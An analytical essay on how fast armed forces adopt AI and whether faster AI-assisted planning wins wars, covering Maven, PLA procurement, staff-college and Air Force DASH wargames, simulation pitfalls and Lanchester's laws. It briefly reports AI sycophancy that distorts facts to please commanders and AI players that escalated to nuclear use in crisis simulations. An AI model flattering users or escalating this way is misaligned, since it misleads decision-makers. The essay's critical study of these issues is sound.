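How long a military takes to field a new AI model depends on whether it already has a system to add the model to. The Pentagon took four days to add Gemini to an existing system, while NATO took 15 months to build its Maven system. A state that already has such a system can turn most of its lead in models into a lead in deployed capability, at least for office work and intelligence analysis. For armed drones, it may have to repeat much of the testing with every new model.

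### The navy that invented the aircraft carrier

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed *adoption-capacity theory* to explain why some armed forces adopt an innovation sooner than others. The theory considers how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. The money required, or "financial intensity", depends on each unit's cost and on whether the underlying technology has a commercial market or only a military one. Forces also need "organisational capital", the ability to change how they work. They need more of it when an innovation disrupts what they see as their main task or threatens the standing of their elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Forces that are younger, spend heavily on research and define their task broadly tend to adapt more easily.

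If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states will adopt it and stay ahead. If it requires major reorganisation, the strongest power may fail to adopt it, and the balance of power can shift. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best at using battleships, so it wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships. They saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power, and they overtook Britain in using it.

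Copying the way carriers were used was much harder than copying the ship. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. China's navy had been working on it for 20 years when Horowitz wrote, and was only starting to become competent. Britain's lead in inventing the carrier did not last, but navies that learned to operate carriers well had an advantage that rivals could not quickly remove.

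How easily armed forces adopt AI depends on the job it does. Project Maven, the American programme behind the present system, began as software for analysing drone video. Horowitz expected forces to adopt it fairly easily because it threatened nobody's career. He contrasted it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. The US Navy chose instead to buy a refuelling drone that would support crewed aircraft.

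Events in 2026 fit his distinction. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). This progress is fast, but it is the easier kind of adoption, so it is weak evidence that American forces would give up crewed aircraft or reorganise their staffs if AI made that the better choice.

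The comparison with the Royal Navy is limited because Britain's battleship admirals were at the top of their service, whereas Hegseth and, by David's account, NATO's senior commanders want more AI. Hegseth threatened to review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of it. But the officers in David's "frozen middle" do much of the daily work, and support from the top achieves less without funding. The Cipher Brief complains that the Pentagon's budget did not follow its January strategy.

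### The Chinese military

China's fielding delay matters just as much to the calculation, but outsiders know much less about it. Most of the evidence comes from purchasing documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and found that the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of war. A separate report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. Having so many suppliers could create healthy competition or produce many systems that don't work together.

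Later records show the PLA turning to general-purpose models that civilians also use. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that two US House committees found the PLA had sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The PLA also used such models to train for cyber-attacks and explored running them on isolated networks to write software and operate agents. Purchasing records show what a force wants and sometimes what it has bought, but rarely whether the technology works.

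Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told a defence conference in December 2026 that over the past year China had been adding AI to its version of the Joint Fires Network "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick (2026), in *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks*). The Joint Fires Network is an American system that links sensors and weapons across the services. Rounds has access to secret intelligence, but he gave no figures, so we can't use his remark to estimate how long China takes to field new AI.

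The PLA also has problems adopting AI. Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" in June. A sycophantic model distorts facts to fit its user's beliefs, which could be especially harmful in an army where subordinates already hesitate to contradict a commander. PLA Daily has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise can be kept. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, while the US has data from two decades of military and intelligence operations, which Hegseth's strategy counts as an advantage that no other military can copy.

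None of this establishes which side fields AI faster. The Cipher Brief asserts that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States must first pass a bill. Thousands of separate tenders and contracts suggest a slower process. But if the American lead in models is only about six months, China could offset it by fielding its models six months faster than the United States does.

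### Commercial or military-only technology

How long a first-mover advantage lasts also depends on who develops the technology. In 2018, Horowitz described two possible futures for military AI. In one, the important military uses rely on commercial AI. Companies want customers everywhere, competitors copy profitable products and researchers publish their methods, so many countries would catch up quickly. Advanced militaries would then have AI of similar quality and have to compete through numbers, training and better ways of fighting.

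If the important military uses of AI instead come from research with no civilian purpose, a rival would have to steal the technology or work it out from what it could observe, and the first state to use it would keep its advantage for longer. The American lead in stealth aircraft followed this pattern, though Horowitz considered stealth unusually hard to copy. He thought software for coordinating a whole battle at machine speed might also come from purely military research, since companies have little need for it.

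He expected the cost of computing power to matter in both cases. If training an advanced model is expensive, few countries can do it. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so the model can spread to states that could not have trained it.

So far, militaries have mostly got their AI models from commercial developers. According to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, China's best models come from commercial laboratories rather than the government, and the PLA is deploying them. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese military researchers have also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that rivals can copy abilities from the public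 models on which the Pentagon's systems depend, without breaking into those systems. Paul Scharre (2026) concludes that the United States will not have the kind of lead in AI and drones that it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

Mythos is a partial exception to the rapid spread of commercial technology. A company developed it, but the US government briefly cut off foreigners' access to it, and American officials have been testing whether it can break into highly protected foreign networks. Commercial technology spreads quickly only if companies are willing and free to sell it, and governments can restrict a model they regard as a weapon. Sanger and colleagues report that China may be only months from having comparable models, so the restriction may not preserve the advantage for long.

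The systems around the models are closer to Horowitz's military-only case. A rival that copies a model still has to connect it to its own secret data and missile batteries and train officers to use it, because no company sells this ready-made. The United States may therefore keep an advantage in command systems after it has lost its lead in models, but China could gain that advantage if it builds better systems first.

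## What AI adds to wargaming and planning

A military staff plans how its forces could carry out a mission and can test those plans in a *wargame* before anyone fights. Players take the two sides, usually called Blue (friendly) and Red (enemy), and move in turns. An umpire or a set of rules determines each side's losses in each exchange. Planning and wargaming consist mostly of reading, calculating and writing, so AI can help with them without any new weapons.

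### From the mission to the commander's choice

War on the Rocks describes an operational planning team as a temporary group of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other branches. After analysing the mission, the team develops candidate plans, called courses of action, and compares them by playing out each one in rounds of action, reaction and counteraction. Doing this by hand is slow, so a team has time to consider only a few plans and enemy responses.

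On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, wargamed their campaign plans with an AI agent built on Vantage, an Army data platform. They had spent three days planning the campaign, which was against a powerful enemy in the Indo-Pacific. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by instructors and students at the college and published in Small Wars Journal, describes the procedure.

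The college first loaded the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of the probability that a missile destroys its target. Language models reason poorly about maps, so the officers laid a lettered and numbered grid over their map and gave every position as a grid reference. An out-of-date list of units at this stage would cause errors in every later step.

Splitting the work among several agents can also introduce mistakes. In an experiment that Small Wars Journal also covered, one agent combined the work of two others into a timeline, a mission statement and proposed criteria for judging the plans. Another agent turned this material into briefing slides without access to the original scenario, so it could not have detected any misreading of the scenario by an earlier agent.

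The students at the college wrote their own courses of action, but many tools now propose them. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how this went for a team at the US Army War College. In July 2025, the team asked for a course of action from Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took half an hour to notice, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. The AI made the original mistake, but it did most of its damage because the players had stopped looking for alternatives.

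The staff then needs an enemy response and *adjudication*, the wargamers' term for judging the result. At the college, officers entered each unit's task, purpose and location in a spreadsheet. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on what had happened, including losses, new positions, fuel stocks and anything Blue had learned about Red. Because the same agent produced Red's reaction and judged the outcome, one wrong assumption about the enemy could distort both.

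The officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each reply, and they often had to correct it. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated its missile salvos, and they stopped supply units from moving without orders. When the exchange became too long for the agent's memory, they had to brief it again. AI can also get arithmetic wrong. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, from the Army War College, warns that Donovan would guess at a movement time instead of calculating it. Developers can largely fix that by having ordinary software do the calculations, but this doesn't work for mistaken ideas about how the enemy will behave.

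Ranking depends on what the staff values. The college's groups scored their plans on criteria such as tempo and sustainability. With equal weights, a plan that scores 8 for tempo and 5 for sustainability ties with one that scores 6 and 7, so the plan that does better on the more heavily weighted criterion ranks first. Software can add up the scores, but it can't determine how much risk to supplies a faster advance is worth. The commander makes the final choice, though only from the plans left after the earlier steps.

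### What the staff college found

The two groups completed a total of nine full turns in under three hours, while groups working without AI managed one or two each in the same time. That is a useful gain, between two and five times as many turns per group. The article overstates it by equating the nine turns with 900 because the agent ran hundreds of random variations within each one. Those variations give a better estimate of a move's losses, but they don't give the staff more moves to learn from.

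Planning also showed signs of improvement. The groups with AI identified 40% more risks and possible branches of the plan, and in the sixth turn the agent found a fuel shortage that the logistics planners had missed at a staging base. But the article mentions neither random assignment nor blind grading, and it advocates making the method standard in the Army, so the fuel shortage is better evidence than the 40% figure.

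Another experiment at the college had no human comparison group but shows more about how such tools fail. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* reports that when officers gave their agent a detailed list of every friendly action, the results consistently favoured Blue. On a second plan, they compared an agent given the detailed list with one given only the main effort and key tasks. The officers found the second agent's results much more realistic, though nobody had fought the battle, so they could only judge realism by what experienced officers expected.

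The staff's expectations weren't always right either. In one turn, three Blue companies attacked more than five enemy ones, and the agent calculated that Blue would keep 75% of its combat power and the enemy 40%. The staff thought this was far too optimistic. The agent had counted all the air and artillery support in the plan, while the officers had assumed without realizing it that the support would achieve little. When they reran the turn with weak support, Blue fell to 55%. The agent had applied its tables correctly, and its result exposed the officers' assumption, but the rerun could not test whether the tables themselves were right.

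### Sixteen times faster at one task

The most quoted figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to build a planning tool and test it with serving personnel. For DASH-2 in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon system for a given target. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, made these choices first without AI and then with it.

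In an Air Force DASH wargame, machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions, according to the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund (DefenseScoop, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

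The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), repeats the figure of 30 but not the factor of 16. It says the machines responded in under ten seconds. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the job took about ten minutes without AI, which would make the tools at least 60 times faster. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds. By those figures, AI was about 120 times faster overall and 400 times faster per plan. Perhaps the factor of 16 includes the time people spent reading and choosing, but none of these accounts explains how the Air Force calculated it.

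They also don't give an overall count of usable plans. According to the official account, accuracy was "on par with human performance", and one company's recommendations were 70% valid but would have been over 90% valid with a single fix. At 70%, a list of 6,000 solutions would contain 1,800 bad ones. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as picking the wrong sensor for the weather, and only an expert would catch a mistake like that. The tools ranked their solutions, so nobody had to read thousands of them. But a thirtyfold increase in output is much less useful than it sounds, because a battle manager can use only one or two solutions at a time.

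DASH-3, held two months later, is stronger evidence because it tested complete courses of action and measured their quality. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

Ohlund gave several reasons not to treat this as a fair contest, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators worked under stress with unfamiliar, unclassified data. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up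 every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing so that its software could read them, and the one-minute figure doesn't include that work. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools. One identified objects, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third produced courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time. His estimate appears in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), published before the Air Force had finished analysing the data. It is one officer's impression, but a five- or sixfold gain across a chain of tasks is probably better evidence of practical value than a 400-fold gain on one of them. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2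 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that the next sprint turned to game theory and to problems with no perfect answer, but gives no performance figures for it.

### Why the whole cycle speeds up much less

Planning is only part of what a force does between one decision and the next, so making it faster speeds up the whole cycle by much less. A force on a 72-hour cycle might plan for 24 hours and spend the other 48 issuing orders, moving, fighting, resupplying and finding out what happened. If planning became 16 times faster, it would take 1.5 hours and the cycle would fall to 49.5 hours, making the cycle about 1.45 times as fast. Even instant planning would make it only 1.5 times as fast.

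Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is one third and *s* is 16.

| What speeds up | Planning (hours) | Everything else (hours) | Cycle (hours) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 48 | 72 | 1 |
| One of 13 equal planning steps, 16 times | 22.3 | 48 | 70.3 | 1.02 |
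| All planning, by 36% | 15.4 | 48 | 63.4 | 1.14 |
| All planning, 16 times | 1.5 | 48 | 49.5 | 1.45 |
| All planning 16 times, everything else twice | 1.5 | 24 | 25.5 | 2.8 |

The row with 13 steps uses the Air Force's model of planning, in which generating courses of action is one of the 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. The steps surely don't take equal time, so the 1.02 only illustrates why a result from one step shouldn't be applied to the whole. The 36% is a seller's claim from Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which cites results from Thunderforge, a project with the American commands for the Pacific and Europe.

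To halve the cycle to 36 hours, this force would have to cut its other 48 hours to 34.5. AI could save some of that time by helping lower headquarters turn the order into their own plans and helping analysts work out from drone video whether a strike succeeded. But it won't make trucks and ships go faster, and crews will still have to sleep. Approval can also become the bottleneck if a staff that produces a plan in 90 minutes must wait until the next morning for a general or an ally to agree to it.

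Faster planning saves proportionally more time in operations where little has to physically move. If planning takes 20 hours of a cyber operation's 24-hour cycle, making the planning 16 times faster would cut the cycle to 5.25 hours, or about 4.6 times faster overall.

A staff may also prefer to keep its cycle the same length. In the 72-hour example, AI frees 22.5 hours, which the staff could use to start planning later with fresher information, give its troops longer to prepare, or test more plans. The groups at the staff college tested more plans, fitting more turns into the same afternoon. This can be useful if it leads to a better plan, even if the plan isn't ready any sooner.

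### More simulations of the wrong enemy

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) repeats a Vietnam War story, which it labels apocryphal, told by James Willbanks, a military historian at the Command and General Staff College. In the story, Pentagon officials in 1967 fed a computer punched cards with the numbers of ships, tanks, helicopters and everything else they could count. They asked when the United States would win and went home for the weekend. On Monday they found a card saying the United States had won in 1965.

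The joke works because the data left out how long the other side was willing to keep fighting. Data from the real war was also misleading, because American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

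AI lets planners run a model many more times, but the extra runs don't correct the model's false assumptions. RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) describes a system under development at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that would play through thousands of variations, where a staff might once have played out three plans. Chance makes the results of a few runs unreliable, and this random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but a false assumption pushes every run in the same direction, so adding runs doesn't reduce its effect.

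An invented example shows how much this can matter. Plan A is a bold attack that succeeds 90% of the time if the enemy's reserve stays put, but only 20% of the time if it counter-attacks. Plan B is more cautious and succeeds 70% of the time if the reserve stays put and 65% if it counter-attacks. The simulation assumes a 10% chance of a counter-attack, but the real chance is 60%.

| | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds |
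|---|---|---|
| In the simulation (10% chance of counter-attack) | 83% | 69.5% |
| In reality (60% chance) | 48% | 67% |

Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of Plan A's result from about 3.8 percentage points to 0.4. The staff is now almost certain that Plan A succeeds 83% of the time, but that estimate is still 35 points too high. The staff also still picks the wrong plan, and the extra runs make it more confident in that choice.

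Those runs would be much more useful if the staff varied the assumption. They would find that Plan B is better whenever the chance of a counter-attack exceeds about 31%. The intelligence officers would then know what to look for, and the commander would have a reason to avoid Plan A if they couldn't find it. The staff college's rerun with weak air and artillery support was a small test of this kind, but such tests work only for assumptions that somebody thinks to vary.

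Wilcox and Metcalf describe an Army War College exercise in July 2025 in which students had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by design, can't reason its way to a possibility that has no precedent in its data. That is far too much to infer from this case. Taiwan's relevance to a crisis with China has plenty of precedent, and the students missed it too. The AI was also GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and even at METR's older pace the time horizon would have doubled more than four times since then. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. But the exercise does show that a staff and its AI can overlook the same possibility, in which case the AI won't catch the staff's mistake.

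On 30 November 2026 the Air Force described how it hopes to model the enemy better. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said it would use AI to develop plans for both Blue and Red. The service has asked companies for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a wargame and play against each other or against people. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also reports that Niewood admitted the Air Force doesn't really know how to represent the fog of war, even on its own side. He thinks AI "personas" of commanders and operators might help. There is little to base Chinese personas on, because China has fought no major war since 1979. A persona that draws on published doctrine may follow it in situations where a real general under fire might not.

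The Marine Corps' "Mindgame" tournament pits military personnel, civilian officials and contractors against an AI from the company Strategy Robot, in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the AI has no fixed script and uses game theory to adapt its plans to what the players do. Afterwards, players can discuss their mistakes with a language model that has the data from their games.

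An AI opponent that searches for whatever beats the players doesn't need a detailed theory of how Chinese generals behave, and it may find weaknesses that a scripted enemy would never exploit. But the simulation has to model ships, drones and sensors accurately, because otherwise a winning move may depend on an error in the software. The organisers scheduled the tournament for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it had no results by early December. The results will show how well the AI plays this simulation against people. If the AI wins, it would be worth training against, but its plans might still fail at sea.

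### When the AI player reaches for nuclear weapons

A simulated enemy's behaviour can also be hard to explain, most worryingly when it escalates. In Kenneth Payne's crisis simulations, AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected something similar when they had AI play two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis, but the countries made some nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides still found a way out of the crisis, this time without nuclear demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

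This suggests that the objectives of the game, more than any general tendency in the models, produced the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have a different explanation, which is that the models' training text contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson say they can't tell which is right because they ran each of their three versions only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. To separate these influences, researchers would need to run at least four versions of the same crisis many times each, covering every combination of with or without a set objective and with or without a menu.

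Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, discusses the same problem in the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026). According to its summary, AI models tend to escalate "once the stakes turn open-ended". This seems to conflict with League and Dawson's result, where the trouble began after Red received a definite goal. But both may be true, because a definite goal can still leave open how much a player should risk for it.

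A planning staff risks mistaking an effect of the simulation's set-up for a forecast. If the staff orders its simulated Red to win, the result may be a nuclear exchange that leads it to reject a sound plan. A Red with no firm aim may instead accept a peaceful way out that a real government would refuse. Until someone finds the cause, the staff should take such a result seriously only if it still appears after changes to Red's instructions, the format of the moves and the underlying model.

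### What a year's head start could teach a staff

The methods spread quickly. The officers who built the staff college's wargame say another staff could adopt it after three to five days of preparation, and the DASH teams wrote their tools in two weeks. The developers also publish much of what they learn, so a Chinese officer can read in Small Wars Journal, without running his own tests, that detailed instructions made an agent favour its own side.

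A rival would find it harder to learn how the tools perform on its own problems. A staff that spent a year comparing its AI's forecasts with live exercises would learn how much fuel its brigades burn, how late its convoys run and which kinds of forecast its officers should distrust. Those findings would be specific to that force, so they would be little use to a rival that stole them, except as intelligence about it. The rival would have to hold its own exercises. A better model might help it analyse the results sooner, but the exercises would still be limited by how fast ships and trucks can move.

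Some of this knowledge goes out of date. Officers who have learned how one model behaves may have to start again with its successor, but records of fuel and movement stay useful for as long as the force keeps the same equipment. The head start would help least with predicting the enemy. In an exercise, the staff's own colleagues play the enemy, or an AI does using their assumptions, so a year of practice may mainly make the staff better at defeating the enemy they already imagine.

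## Whether better and faster decisions win wars

The best-known argument that faster decisions win wars comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In the 1970s he described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting, which soldiers now call the *OODA loop*. The Dutch research institute HCSS (2025) traces the idea to dogfights, where a pilot who goes through this cycle faster than the enemy can gain a decisive advantage.

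Suppose Red's scouts see Blue's tanks at a crossroads, and Red orders an artillery barrage. By the time the shells land, Blue has moved on to attack a bridge. Red sends its reserve to the bridge, but it too arrives late. Each of Red's orders fit the situation its scouts had reported, but that situation no longer existed. In charts reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), Boyd argued that, besides responding late, the slower side can't form a picture that matches events, so its enemy seems unpredictable and it falls into confusion.

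How much speed helps depends on how quickly the situation changes. For example, a mobile missile launcher might stay in one place for two hours, and Blue might spot it at a random moment during that stay. If Blue takes three hours to strike, it always misses. If it takes one hour, the launcher is still there half the time, and if it takes 30 minutes, three-quarters of the time. If Blue's missile needs 30 minutes to reach the launcher, even instant decisions can't improve on three-quarters. If the crew then starts moving the launcher every hour, that limit falls to half.

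Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that the advantage in war is moving from the side that can destroy more to the side "who can decide faster without losing control". When AI cuts the time between finding and striking a target from hours to minutes, the enemy has less chance to adapt. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a more extreme version, in which AI predicts the enemy's move and acts first, without waiting for a person, whenever its confidence passes a preset threshold. That would save even more time, but a wrong prediction could start a fight that nobody chose.

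Tempo brings these benefits only if the faster side has accurate, current data, networks that keep working under attack, commanders who understand what their systems are doing, and forces close enough and well enough supplied to carry out the orders. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from NATO's air-power centre (JAPCC), adds that a quick decision can still come at the wrong moment, and that the loop may not describe strategy as well as it describes a single fight. The essay *Speed versus Quickness* gives an example in which the side with the slower loop keeps the initiative because it understands how its enemy is thinking.

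For faster decisions to give an advantage, the enemy must also need to make new decisions. A garrison with good positions, stocks of ammunition and standing orders to shoot at whatever approaches may have little to decide.

### The Gulf War analogy

*Situational Awareness* bases its estimate that a lead of one to three years could be decisive on the coalition's lopsided victory over Iraq in 1991. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and that the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis also had plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers to dislodge an entrenched enemy. He attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust.

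The analogy holds only if a short lead in AI becomes a long lead in weapons, and a long lead in weapons is enough to rout an army. The defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) challenged the second assumption in *Victory Misunderstood*. He agreed that the coalition needed its technology to win the 1991 Gulf War with so few casualties, but argued that the technology was so effective only because the Iraqis made basic mistakes.

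Technology alone doesn't explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines attacked in tanks of 1960s design, without thermal sights or the newest armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the modern M1A1 tank had nearly always lost to skilled opponents with simulated Soviet T-72s, the type that Iraq's best divisions used. Iraqi incompetence isn't a sufficient explanation either. Israel fought badly outclassed armies in 1967, but lost soldiers at more than ten times the coalition's rate.

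Biddle's main evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. An American cavalry troop with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand on the surface. American shells went straight through the sand, and the piles showed the gunners where to aim because nothing else stood out in the flat desert. Iraqi observation posts gave no warning. Many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and taken cover outside their tanks.

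The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army later refought the battle on a computer, changing one or more conditions at a time.

| Conditions in the simulation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but are badly dug in | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis make both errors, US has no thermal sights | 16 |
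| Iraqis make both errors, US has neither thermal sights nor air supremacy | 40 |
| Iraqis make both errors, US attacks in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both errors, by digging in properly and posting reliable lookouts, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles with the same weapons that had given them a near-bloodless victory. The attackers also needed skill, since a badly spaced advance raised their losses more than tenfold. These are simulations of one battle with the weapons of 1991, and Biddle accepted that future weapons might work differently. But they cast serious doubt on the Gulf War as a measure of what 20 or 30 years of technology is worth, because much of the coalition's advantage would have disappeared against an army that avoided those two errors.

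The best reply on Aschenbrenner's behalf comes from the same table, which shows that correcting only one error hardly helped the Iraqis. A defender facing much better technology therefore has to get almost everything right, and an AI that could spot a gap in an enemy's defences within minutes might make even a good army's occasional mistakes disastrous. But AI can also help the defender avoid mistakes, especially elementary ones, which are the easiest to catch. A follower one year behind would still have capable models to check its positions and warning arrangements. It would be most vulnerable to errors that only the leader's AI could recognise, and nobody yet knows how common those would be in a well-trained force.

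### How quality trades against numbers

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how far better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. Suppose Blue has *B* units, each of which destroys *b* enemy units per hour, while Red has *R* units that each destroy *r*. Their losses follow two equations:

*dB/dt = −rR* and *dR/dt = −bB*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *bB² − rR²* stays constant throughout the fight. The side with the larger value of effectiveness times the square of its numbers therefore wins. Numbers are squared because an extra unit adds to its own side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target.

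This is Lanchester's *square law*. If Blue has 100 units, each four times as effective as a Red unit, and Red has 200, the two sides are evenly matched, since 4 × 100² = 1 × 200². A fourfold gain in effectiveness thus offsets a twofold disadvantage in numbers, and a ninefold gain offsets a threefold disadvantage. Blue can achieve a fourfold gain by doubling the rate at which it hits Red and halving the rate at which Red hits it.

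Under the law, a shrinking lead can also suddenly stop being enough to win. If 100 Blue units, each four times as effective as a Red unit, fight 150 Red units, Blue wins with about 66 left. If Red's AI improves until each Blue unit is only twice as effective, Red wins the same battle with 50 left.

The square law assumes that every unit can see and hit every enemy and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the old one. It also assumes that effectiveness stays the same and that nobody retreats, takes cover or brings up reinforcements. If both sides instead fire blindly into an area, a larger force offers more targets, so its strength is effectiveness times number, not number squared. A fourfold gain in effectiveness then offsets a fourfold disadvantage in numbers. Real battles mix the two cases, so the square law helps explain how quality and quantity interact but is a poor way to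 forecast a particular war.

Biddle's simulations show that the assumption of constant effectiveness can be badly wrong. With the same weapons, the Americans destroyed 43 Iraqi vehicles for each one they lost when the Iraqis made both errors, but about 0.6 when the Iraqis made neither. The formula also can't use the tenfold gap in time horizons from METR's tests, because a model that can do tasks ten times as long doesn't make a tank destroy ten times as many enemies.

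### Weisiger's argument and the replies to it

Weisiger separately considers the advantages AGI could provide through better decisions and through faster ones. He thinks a capable enemy limits both, and that winning battles may not produce the intended political result.

His point about judgement comes from game theory. In a contest against an intelligent opponent, each side learns to be unpredictable, mixing its choices so that no single counter-move always works. Suppose an attacker must choose between two roads and the defender can block only one. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, and greater intelligence can't improve those odds. Weisiger stresses that Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which looks like a triumph of planning, was also a gamble. If the French and British had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off the German army in the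 Ardennes. AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. AI also makes strange errors, and an enemy would look for them.

Real armies are more predictable than the theory recommends, though. If a defender habitually blocks the northern road 60% of the time, an attacker whose AI detects the pattern can attack in the south and succeed 60% of the time. Over nine such battles, the attacker's chance of winning the majority rises from 50% to 73%. The defender can remove that advantage without AI by tossing a coin to decide which road to block. But a coin won't help if the attacker's AI finds a third route that the defender never thought of. Superior judgement is therefore worth most when it finds new options, a case that Weisiger's argument about unpredictability doesn't cover.

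His argument about prepared defences is stronger. Modern firepower inflicts heavy losses on any army that masses its forces, so defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AGI could find the way through with the smallest losses, but thousands of people might still die.

AGI could direct drone swarms faster than any human staff, but an enemy targets effective weapons first and develops countermeasures, as both sides have done against drones in Ukraine. A force that uses AI well would keep losing its best equipment, and how long it could keep up the pace would depend on how fast factories and supply lines replaced the losses. Weisiger adds that many benefits of speed arrive well before AGI, so a follower with weaker AI would have them too.

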